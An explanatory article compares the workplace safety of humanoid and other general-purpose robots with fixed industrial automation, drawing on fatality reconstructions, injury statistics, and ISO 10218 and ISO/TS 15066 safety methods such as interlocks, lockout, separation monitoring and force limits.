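# General-purpose robots and fixed automation at work: how their safety compares

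## What is being compared?

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move parts and tools in factories. General Motors began using the first one in 1961 to unload hot castings from a die-casting machine, and more than four million are now in use worldwide. Many stand in a workcell, an area closed off from people by fences or sensors. Fixed automation means these closed-off robots and other machinery that repeats a programmed task in a set place.

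General-purpose robots are newer than fixed automation. Their makers want one machine to do many tasks in spaces built for people, so these robots usually move around, and many are humanoids, with a head, a torso, two arms and, most often, two legs. Car plants and warehouses, where fixed automation has had decades to become safe, are now trying them out. Whether they make workers there safer depends on the job and the robot. Comparing "a humanoid" with "an industrial arm" is a poor way to find out, because the two usually differ in both body and controller.

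### Body and controller

A robot arm bolted to the floor can reach only a fixed space, which an engineer can mark on a plan. A wheeled robot can go anywhere the floor allows, but it normally stays upright when its motors are off. A dynamically balanced robot stays upright only while its motors and controller are working, so cutting the power, a long-standing protective measure in factories, makes it fall.

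The controller varies separately. A programmed controller carries out motions and rules that an engineer wrote, including any responses to sensors. A learned policy is a controller that developers train on data to turn sensor readings, and often instructions, into movements. Nobody specified how it should respond to a given camera image, and its response can't be determined beforehand by reading the code.

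| Machine | Body | Usual controller |
|---|---|---|
| Caged welding arm | Bolted down | Programmed: the same path for every car body |
| Collaborative arm (limits its speed or force so that people can work beside it) | Bolted down, often without a fence | Programmed |
| Warehouse vehicle | Wheeled and stable | Programmed routes and stopping rules |
| Wheeled mobile manipulator (an arm on a driving base) | Wheeled, stable unless it reaches too far with a heavy load | Programmed driving; programmed or learned arm |
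| Humanoid | Usually dynamically balanced; some have wheels | Balance often learned; tasks programmed or learned |

The right-hand column shows only what is usual. Many humanoids run fixed programs. In *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives complained that the machines still struggle when a task departs from programmed routines. Conversely, some warehouses run fenced arms that use a neural network trained on images to pick mixed goods out of bins, and the fence works the same way however the grasp is chosen.

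Sales material tends to blur the distinction. The Californian company Figure has a humanoid sorting car parts at BMW, and its *F.03 Arrives at BMW* argues that neither fixed automation nor a six-axis arm could do the job. One reason it gives is that parts arrive shifted or rotated, so hard-coded motions fail. That is a reason to use a learned policy, which a bolted-down arm can also run. The other reason is that the robot must also pull a heavy cart down the line, which requires a mobile robot but not obviously one with legs.

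A robot's physical setup and its method of control should be considered separately because their safety problems have different remedies. A scripted humanoid that slips on oil can still fall on someone next to it, and better training data for its task policy will not prevent that. A caged arm with a learned policy may miss its target, but the worst result is probably a broken part.

### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

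Safety engineers distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Exposure is how often, and for how long, people are within reach of the hazard. Severity is how bad the injury would be. Risk combines severity with the likelihood of injury, which depends on exposure, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether a person can get out of the way.

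When a robot lifts 15-kilogram boxes of metal parts onto a high shelf, the hazard is a falling box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper drops one box in every 1,000 hours of work. If the robot stands in a fenced workcell and a technician spends 20 minutes of each 40-hour week under the shelf while it runs, somebody is in the way for 1/120 of the time, and a box falls where a person is standing about once in 120,000 hours. If the fence is removed and a packer works under the shelf for half of every shift, this happens about once in 2,000 hours. The risk is sixty times higher because the exposure is, although the robot, gripper and boxes are the same. If the boxes held pillows instead, they would fall just as often, but the severity would be almost zero.

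An engineer can do this calculation once for a caged arm, with one load and one reach. A general-purpose robot may carry pillows in the morning and castings in the afternoon, near different people each time. Atlas, the humanoid made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics, can lift 50 kilograms and reach 2.3 metres, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). An engineer assessing such a robot must either assume a load close to the worst it might carry or restrict its tasks.

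### Functional safety and performance levels

A fence lowers risk without any electronics, but other protections work only if a control system acts at the right moment. Functional safety covers this second kind. Its basic unit is the safety function, a part of the control system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. Examples include an emergency stop and the light curtain across the opening of a workcell. When a beam in the curtain detects a leg, a safety controller reads the signal and relays cut the power to the motors.

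Such a chain can fail harmlessly, by stopping the robot for no reason, or it can let the robot keep running when somebody steps through the beam. Engineers call the second kind a dangerous failure, and performance levels (PL) grade safety functions from a to e by how rarely it happens. PL a, the weakest, allows one dangerous failure every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. PL e, the strongest, allows one every 10 million to 100 million hours.

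PL d, a common requirement for industrial robots, is the second-highest level and covers rates from one dangerous failure per 10 million hours to one per 1 million. For a single machine running continuously, that is one failure every 1,140 to 114 years. A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year accumulate 4 million hours, so at the weak end of PL d about four of them would lose the safety function every year. A failure would lead to an injury only if someone needed the function before anyone noticed the fault.

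A performance level (PL) applies to a safety function, not to a whole robot. A humanoid whose emergency stop is rated PL d may still drop boxes often. The rating covers whether the stop takes effect when somebody presses the button, but not whether stopping is safe for a two-legged robot or how well the task controller works. Designers of fixed automation assume that the welding program will sometimes go wrong, so they rely on safety functions that work regardless. Much of the debate about learned policies is over whether the same approach can work for a robot that walks among people.

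### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the newer humanoids run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a neural network that they or others have already trained on images and text from the web. They then collect demonstrations, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. IT之家 reported that trainers at Hyundai's training centre in Georgia are steering Atlas in this way. Training adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image and instruction comes close to what the operator did next. In use, the network receives the current images and the instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. Ordinary motor controllers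 carry these out, and the cycle repeats with new images.

That loop contains no written rule about people. If the robot keeps its grippers away from hands, it does so because its training favoured such movements in similar scenes. How far the behaviour carries over to new scenes depends heavily on the training data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's own test of its Helix 2.5 model on chores such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. No car plant would tolerate a 44% failure rate in a welding arm, but a badly folded towel is harmless and the test did not measure safety.

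### Where humanoids work in late 2026

Shipment figures are a poor guide to how many humanoids are in use at work. The head of a Chinese industry body put the country's shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *China's humanoid robot makers explained*). That leaves roughly 22,000 for the first half, so the two counts almost certainly measure different things.

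Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but that only the low thousands were working and most of the rest were bought for entertainment. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), an analyst's tally of public claims, reports his estimate.

News from the Chinese makers fits that picture. AgiBot delivered its 20,000th robot in September, and on the same day more than 300 of its machines began regular service at an indoor theme park near Macau, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). The industry body spoke of trial lines in factories. According to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026), UBTech, which sells to manufacturers, has a joint venture that aims to sell 10,000 humanoids by 2030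 and to speed the move from demonstrations to large-scale use. That goal implies that the company has not yet reached large-scale use.

The best-documented regular job belongs to Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics. At a warehouse of the logistics firm GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, and GXO counts more than 100,000 totes so far, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reported. After a pilot, GXO began paying for Digit as a service under a contract from June 2024. Nexithon Technologies found only three robots listed for GXO in Agility's investor slides, and revenue of only $174,362 for the whole company in the first half of 2026. Neither company has published how many hours the work took or how often a person had to step in. GXO's chief executive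 has said that the humanoids do not yet earn a return.

Digit has other customers, but the number of robots they use is less certain. The parts maker Schaeffler reports three Digits in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. One of these robots, in South Carolina, loads machine parts into an industrial washer, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). Toyota's Canadian subsidiary has contracted for seven Digits. Agility reports 65,000 operating hours across all its sites, equal to about seven and a half years of one robot running continuously. Descriptions of Digit's status also vary. In its report on Agility's stock-market plans, The Robot Report repeated the company's phrase "active commercial deployments" but also described Digit as being in commercial trials.

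Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has so far come in projects. In 2025 its Figure 02 robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months, according to BMW's spokesman Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. Humanoid.guide's *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics* gives the workload as 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts, or three parts a car, in ten-hour weekday shifts. That project was long, repetitive production work, and it has ended. Figure 02's successor, Figure 03, runs a VLA and sorts incoming parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. BMW calls this a test and names no target quantities, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW has another pilot in Leipzig.

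The other large American makers are at an earlier stage:

- Boston Dynamics committed all of its 2026 Atlas robots to Hyundai's training centre and to Google DeepMind, as Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January. At the centre, Atlas practises sorting car parts in a replica of a production site, Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reported. Hyundai plans to start using it in the Georgia car plant in 2028 and eventually to deploy 25,000. In November an Atlas was also headed to a semiconductor factory, for testing, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026).
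- Apptronik and GXO will expand trials of the Apollo humanoid in 2027. If these meet agreed safety and productivity targets, up to 1,000 robots could follow over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).
- Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted in January that no Optimus robot was doing useful work in the company's factories, as Electrek (2026) reported. By October Tesla had begun early production in California, with customer shipments planned for 2027, according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

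Ticong wrote in August 2026 that industrial humanoids often operate behind barriers. Quartz (2026) reported that Agility presents its next model, Digit 5, as the one that will work alongside people instead of in segregated spaces. Agility had built about ten of these by November, and the first customers were due to get them in the first half of 2027. BMW has mentioned "clearances and spacing" for Figure 03 but has not said whether there is a fence. Much of the experience with humanoids at work therefore comes from jobs that did little to test what happens when a person stands next to the robot.

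## How do fixed robots injure people?

Most of what investigators know about robots hurting workers comes from fixed automation. They have reconstructed a few deaths in detail, and these cases are a better guide to causes than the many more accidents that official records describe in a sentence or two.

### Two deaths in Michigan

Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, kept castings on tall racks served by a five-storey automated system. One-ton carts ran among the racks on rubber wheels and used mechanical arms to shelve and retrieve castings. In January 1979 the system was giving workers wrong counts of the parts in stock, according to trial testimony in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983). Robert Williams, aged 25, was asked to fetch parts by hand, so he climbed into the racks. A cart crushed him from behind on the third level. The machine kept working,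 and nobody found him for another 30 minutes, according to Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023).

A jury found the system's maker, Litton, negligent and awarded Williams's family $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting fault, and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had never sent Williams for training and had let him into the storage area with the lockout off. The lockout keeps the machine from moving when somebody is inside. Sullivan (1987), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, rejected Litton's claim for the Michigan Court of Appeals. Levin (1989) rejected it for the state's Supreme Court because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such damages. Neither court decided whether the lockout had been off.

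The second death happened in July 1984 at a Michigan die-casting company with about 280 employees and two working robots. One of them, a hydraulic robot, pulled each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a quench tank and put it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and took about a minute. A safety rail on two sides of the robot's working area had an interlocked gate that stopped the robot when opened. But the rail left gaps of 32 inches (81 centimetres) and 19 inches (48 centimetres), and a person could walk through without opening the gate.

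CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes the death of a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience in die casting. He carried an air hose into the robot's work area while the robot was running, and may have wanted to blow scrap metal off the floor, a job that another employee usually did with the robot on hold. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel "safety pole" meant to limit stray movements of the arm. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because it was still programmed to finish the movement.

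The man at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers tried several times to free the operator by moving the robot with its teach pendant, the hand-held unit used for programming, but failed. The director of manufacturing then freed him with a pendant from another robot. The operator's heart had stopped, and he died of brain damage five days later, although X-rays showed no broken bones.

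Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin investigated a robot operator's death for the US federal government's workplace safety institute. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986), they concluded that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. He had finished the robot maker's one-week course about three weeks earlier, and both the instructors and his colleagues had warned him not to enter the robot's work area. The conclusion is harsh, because his employer had left a gap nearly a metre wide beside the gate. Neither he nor the management had noticed that a pole installed as a safety measure formed a trap with the back of the robot. After his death the company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

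In both cases a person was within reach of a robot that still had power. Ford's storage system was malfunctioning, but the die-casting robot was running its program correctly when it killed the operator, so a more reliable program would not have saved him.

### Deaths, compensation claims and severe injuries

CDC described the 1984 case as the first documented robot death in the United States, whereas Layne says Williams's was the first. Robot deaths and injuries are hard to identify in American injury statistics, which have had no separate code for robots. Researchers have to search the written descriptions of accidents for likely words and then decide case by case whether the machine was a robot.

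Layne searched the descriptions in the national census of fatal occupational injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read the results, and confirmed 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them (78%), the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power, and 24 descriptions mentioned maintenance. Factories accounted for 32 of the deaths, including 12 at makers of vehicles and other transport equipment. Layne believes he missed some cases, partly because he did not search for words such as "manipulator".

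Non-fatal injuries are far more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) draws on the files of Ohio's public insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 claims, and three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076 as robot-related. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period. Most injuries were minor. In 85% of claims, the insurer paid only for medical care and the worker missed a week or less. The 15% in which workers missed at least eight days accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost. Almost half of that total went to claims from six people whose injuries left them permanently unable to work.

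A third set of records covers only severe injuries. American employers must report amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet.

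| Study | What it counts | Cases | Fixed or stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%); type unknown in the rest |
| Sanders and colleagues | US severe-injury accidents, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |

For most of the years in the table, nearly all factory robots were bolted down, so fixed robots would dominate the accident records even if they were much safer than mobile ones. The table is therefore not evidence that fixed robots are more dangerous. The larger share of mobile robots in the most recent records may reflect the spread of warehouse vehicles, but the three studies select their cases so differently that the comparison is weak.

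### Why these numbers give no accident rate

Comparing the risk of two kinds of robot requires knowing how many hours each kind ran and how much of that time people spent within reach. None of the three studies has either figure. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate a rate per employee, because they lacked reliable staff numbers for some employers.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 355 (96%) happened in manufacturing, but manufacturing also had 89% of the country's industrial robots, so most of the accidents would be expected there.

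The same gap makes the fall in Ohio claims hard to interpret. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Claims would also fall if fewer people worked near robots or if workers became more reluctant to file. The data exclude most very large employers because they insure themselves. Robot-related deaths in the United States stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years that Layne examined, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, but the size of the fall is unknown because worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the number of robots running in American factories.

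*Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) correctly concluded that robot deaths are rare, comparing 27 in OSHA's incident reports from 1984 to 2013 with 4,585 workplace deaths from all causes in 2013 alone. But this comparison doesn't show that working near a robot is safe, because most of the people who died in 2013 never worked near one. The count of 27 is also too low, since Layne found 32 robot deaths in the shorter period from 1992 to 2012.

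The Ohio claims also make it hard to judge how well cages protect people. In 55% of them, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Of the rest, 336 involved uncaged robots and 150 involved caged ones. These counts don't show whether cages reduce the risk of injury, because nobody knows how many robots in Ohio had cages or how many people worked beside the ones that did not.

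Arms built to work safely beside people probably did not cause most of the injuries, even though the study labels 815 claims (76%) "collaborative". The reviewers could classify the robot as uncaged in only 336 claims, so at least 479 of the "collaborative" claims involved a robot that was in a cage or might have been. Manufacturing also produced 68 claims in 2001, before the safety standards for collaborative arms that the study cites (2012 and 2016), and only 23 in 2020.

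The collaborative category is probably so large because the reviewers applied the label broadly. They worked from descriptions of one to three sentences and counted assembly, material handling, inspection and welding as collaborative applications, whereas OSHA reserves the term for applications designed for direct interaction with workers. Welders were the largest occupational group in the Ohio claims, and many of the 815 people were probably loading parts or welding beside an ordinary industrial arm.

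Some "robot-related" injuries happen without a robot hitting anyone. In 19% of the Ohio claims, the robot had no power. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts or loading a machine, made up 21% of claims, and falls, slips and trips another 11%. Five falls in the construction industry cost about $1.3 million, or 15% of the total cost of all claims over 20 years. A humanoid that took over the lifting might prevent some of the strains, but comparing its safety with that of fixed robots would require counting the same kinds of injury for both.

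Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, according to figures that Sanderson and colleagues cite. Assuming each robot ran for 4,000 hours that year, there was one accident per 160,000 robot-hours. Agility's Digit humanoids have logged 65,000 hours. At the Swedish rate, 65,000 hours would produce 0.4 accidents on average, so even an accident-free record could not show that a Digit is safer than an industrial robot of the 1970s. The calculation also ignores how close people stood to the machines, which could differ by a factor of a hundred between a fenced robot and an unfenced one.

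### Jams, cleaning and unexpected restarts

Layne found a mention of maintenance in the descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths. The type of work is known for 17 of these, and in 12 of those cases the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share of maintenance deaths is probably higher. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 descriptions up to 2004 but in 16 of the 22 after that, and Layne thinks fuller record-keeping may explain the difference.

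Four early deaths in Japan, which Sanderson and colleagues compared with the die-casting case, follow the same course:

- A repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was operating, and it pushed him into a grinding machine.
- A worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot crushed him.
- Another worker had stepped between a robot and an industrial planer. He switched the robot back on before he was completely out of the way.
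- A worker started a welding robot while a colleague, who was not expecting it to move, was still within its reach.

The last case shows how hard it is to tell whether a motionless robot is safe to approach. It may have no power, or it may be waiting for a part to arrive, a sensor to clear or somebody to press a button, and then it can move at full speed a moment later. OSHA points out that complex programs often contain movements that rarely occur, so even a robot working normally can surprise people who know it well.

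A robot may restart as soon as someone clears a fault. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe an accident in which this happened in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. In 2015, a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle. Investigators believe that a 45-year-old warehouse worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove a piece of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. He was outside the sensors' field of view. With the plastic gone, the forklift resumed work as designed and lowered its forks, crushing him. The forklift was a mobile robot, so this kind of accident does not depend on the machine being fixed in place.

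Layne describes two similar deaths. In one, a light sensor was tripped by accident, and a robotic platform struck a worker. In the other, a man was on top of a robot at an injection-moulding machine, looking for tools he had recently used for maintenance, when the machine started its next cycle automatically.

Sanderson and colleagues found a violated safety measure in all five of the fatal cases they compared. Rule-breaking explains non-fatal injuries less well. In two early surveys cited by CDC, unauthorised entry accounted for only 11% of robot injuries in Japan and 5% in Sweden, and the largest share happened during programming or repair. Most of those people presumably had permission to be there. Programmers often have to stand close to a powered robot to see exactly where its tool goes.

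The pattern is also weaker for injuries than for deaths. Among 36 Swedish accidents, 15 happened during repair, programming or set-up and 14 during normal operation. But robots spend far more time in normal operation, so an hour of repair, programming or set-up must be much more dangerous.

Fencing explains much of this, because normally nobody is within reach while a caged robot repeats its task. The programmed movement therefore seldom injures anyone, however fast or heavy the arm, but it can kill a person in its path, as it did in the die-casting cell. People mostly enter the cage because a part has jammed, a sensor is dirty or the machine has stopped for no obvious reason, and the robot injures them when it starts again.

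## How is fixed automation made safe?

A caged robot mostly endangers people who enter the cage, so engineers must protect them as well as the people working outside. Their main guide is ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the fences.

OSHA describes a three-step order for choosing protections. Engineers first try to design out the hazard, for instance by using a weaker robot. If a hazard remains, they add guards and safety functions. Training, warning signs and protective clothing come last because they work only when people remember them; the die-casting operator in Michigan died despite training and warnings.

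### Guards and interlocks

The simplest protection is a fence that nobody can walk around or reach through. To go in, a worker opens a gate fitted with an interlock, a switch that signals a safety controller to stop the robot. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. Somebody has to press a reset button outside the fence, with a clear view of the cell, and then give a separate start command. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists this restart interlock among the safety functions missing from the 2011 edition of Part 1.

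Parts also have to get in and out, often through an opening with a light curtain. A curtain doesn't hold anyone back, so it has to be far enough away for the robot to stop before a person gets there. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard formula for the distance:

S = K × T + C

The distance between a light curtain and the nearest point the robot can reach must be at least K × T + C. K is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. T is the time between the beam being broken and the robot standing still. C allows for how far a hand can get through before the curtain detects it, and equals 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If somebody walks in, d is 30 millimetres and the robot stops in half a second, the minimum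 distance is 800 + 128 millimetres, or about 93 centimetres.

Engineers can make the cell smaller by limiting the robot's reach, either with steel stops on its joints or with software limits that the safety controller enforces. They also have to avoid creating places inside the cell where a person could be trapped, such as at the "safety pole" in Michigan. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 2, cites a standard on minimum gaps that calls for half a metre wherever a machine could crush a person's body.

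### Lockout and manual mode

A robot that stops when the gate opens may still have power, so American employers have to use lockout for cleaning and repairs. The worker switches off the robot's energy supply, puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so nobody else can turn the robot back on. The worker must also make safe any energy stored in the machine, for example in springs, capacitors or pressurised cylinders.

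Two accidents described by OSHA show why a robot's power needs to be locked out with a padlock, not just switched off, during servicing. In one, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally hit the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. In the other, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it caused the sensor to send the signal for the robot to continue, and the robot hit the worker.

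Lockout can't be used for jobs that require the robot to move, such as teaching it a new path or tracing a fault. For these, the programmer puts the robot into manual mode, which limits every part of it to 250 millimetres per second. The programmer also holds a three-position enabling switch, usually on the teach pendant, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might.

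At 250 millimetres per second, an arm travels 12.5 centimetres in half a second, which gives the programmer a chance to step back. The programmer needs room to do so, because a heavy arm can crush someone against a wall even at low speed. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that the mode selector must also lock in each position, for example with a removable key. The programmer can then take the key into the cell so that nobody outside can switch the robot back to automatic.

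Manual mode still protects people less well than a fence or a padlock, because some of the cell's normal safeguards may be off and safety depends largely on the programmer staying alert.

### Three ways to stop

A protective stop is automatic. If a gate opens or somebody breaks a light beam, the safety controller stops the robot. An emergency stop needs a person to notice the danger and press a button. Designers therefore treat it as a backup, and the current standard sets a lower default performance level for it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the defaults as PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop.

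Either kind of stop can work in different ways. Engineers sort them into three stop categories, according to what happens to the power:

| Stop category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety system cuts power to the motors at once, and brakes stop the arm | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, then the safety system cuts their power | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control and hold it still | On |

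A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so it works even if the robot's main controller has crashed. But the joints may stop at different rates, so the arm can swing off its path and hit a fixture. A category 1 stop brakes the arm under control before cutting power, which normally keeps it on its path, and a timer can cut the power even if the braking fails. An emergency stop must be one of these two types, so it always ends with the motors off.

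Category 2 suits a robot that stops many times a day because people keep coming near it. The robot can resume as soon as they leave, and its electrical switches wear out more slowly. But the motors still have power and could move the arm again at any moment, so a separate safety function has to monitor the stopped arm and cut the power if it moves.

Cutting the power makes an arm safe only if something holds it up. Most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition explicitly requires the arm to stay in a safe position after a power failure and addresses gravity and stored energy. The edition also covers moving the robot without drive power, which can be the only way to free someone it has pinned.

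### Keeping a safe distance without a fence

Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a robot cell does not need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can also protect people. She led the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. In one of the three fenceless methods, hand guiding, a person steers the arm while holding down a switch. The other two let the robot follow its own program while people are nearby.

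Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before touching them. The required distance is the sum of five parts, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes out almost term by term:

S = person's travel + robot's travel before it reacts + braking distance + intrusion allowance + measurement uncertainties

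Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake at a steady rate.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Braking distance | 1 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 0.2 |
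| Intrusion allowance, for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before it registers | Given | 0.2 |
| Uncertainty about where the person and robot are | Given | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **1.4** |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person's movement, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance. Slowing the robot reduces both. At 0.25 metres per second, with equally strong brakes, the same robot would stop within 0.2 seconds of detecting the person and would need a total of about 0.66 metres.

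Many cells slow the robot before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the protective field. If the protective field ended at 1.4 metres and the warning field at 2.4 metres, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.9 metres away.

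The calculated separation distance is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a slow robot and a person moving at 0.8 metres per second. If the robot brakes steadily, the paper's values give a separation of about 35 centimetres. Using 2 metres per second, the speed engineers use for a reaching hand, would increase the distance to about 63 centimetres.

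The required distance between a robot and a person can also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case where the robot reacts 60 milliseconds later, its brakes weaken and its sensor measurements become less certain. The required distance grows from about 1.9 metres to 2.86 metres, with weaker braking accounting for 70 centimetres of the increase. A robot two metres from a person, which was far enough away before these changes, is now 86 centimetres too close.

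Stopping a bolted-down arm safely is manageable because the maker can measure its stopping time and distance with its heaviest load at full speed. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) includes a required method for measuring both. OSHA says employers should keep checking them after the robot is in use.

### Limiting the force of contact

The second method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people as long as the contact does not hurt them. Some arms are too weak or slow to do harm. Others have force or torque sensors that trigger safety functions to slow or stop the arm when it meets resistance.

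The limits come largely from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a metal test surface of 1.4 square centimetres against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The results became limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots working beside people.

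These tests used slow, sustained pressure, like that on a hand trapped between a gripper and a table. People tolerate a short knock better, so the specification allows twice as much force in most places if contact lasts less than half a second. It also gives each body region a stiffness and an effective mass, the two other quantities in the body model that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) uses. Some of the specification's values are:

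| Body region | Force limit when trapped (newtons) | Force limit for a brief knock (newtons) | Stiffness (newtons per millimetre) | Effective mass (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | None: engineers must prevent contact | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |

A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. Effective mass is the mass that resists being pushed away. The specification gives the thigh the mass of the whole body because a standing person's thigh can't recoil as easily as a hand can.

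An engineer who wants to program a robot needs a speed limit, not a force limit. Zanella and colleagues show how to get from one to the other by treating the flesh as a spring between two masses. When the robot hits the person, the spring compresses until both are moving at the same speed. The energy stored at that moment must not exceed what the spring holds at the permitted force, which gives:

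v = (F ÷ √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the highest permitted speed at impact, F the force limit, k the stiffness, m_R the robot's effective mass and m_H that of the body region. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load therefore has an estimated effective mass of 15 kilograms. Its highest permitted speed is about 0.54 metres per second for an impact with the chest and about 1.35 for an impact with a free hand.

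A hand against a table can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating it as infinitely heavy, which the specification does not do. With the lower force limit for trapped body parts, the permitted speed falls to 0.13 metres per second, a tenth of the speed for a free hand. Moving the table away from the robot's path can therefore improve both safety and productivity more than buying a lighter arm.

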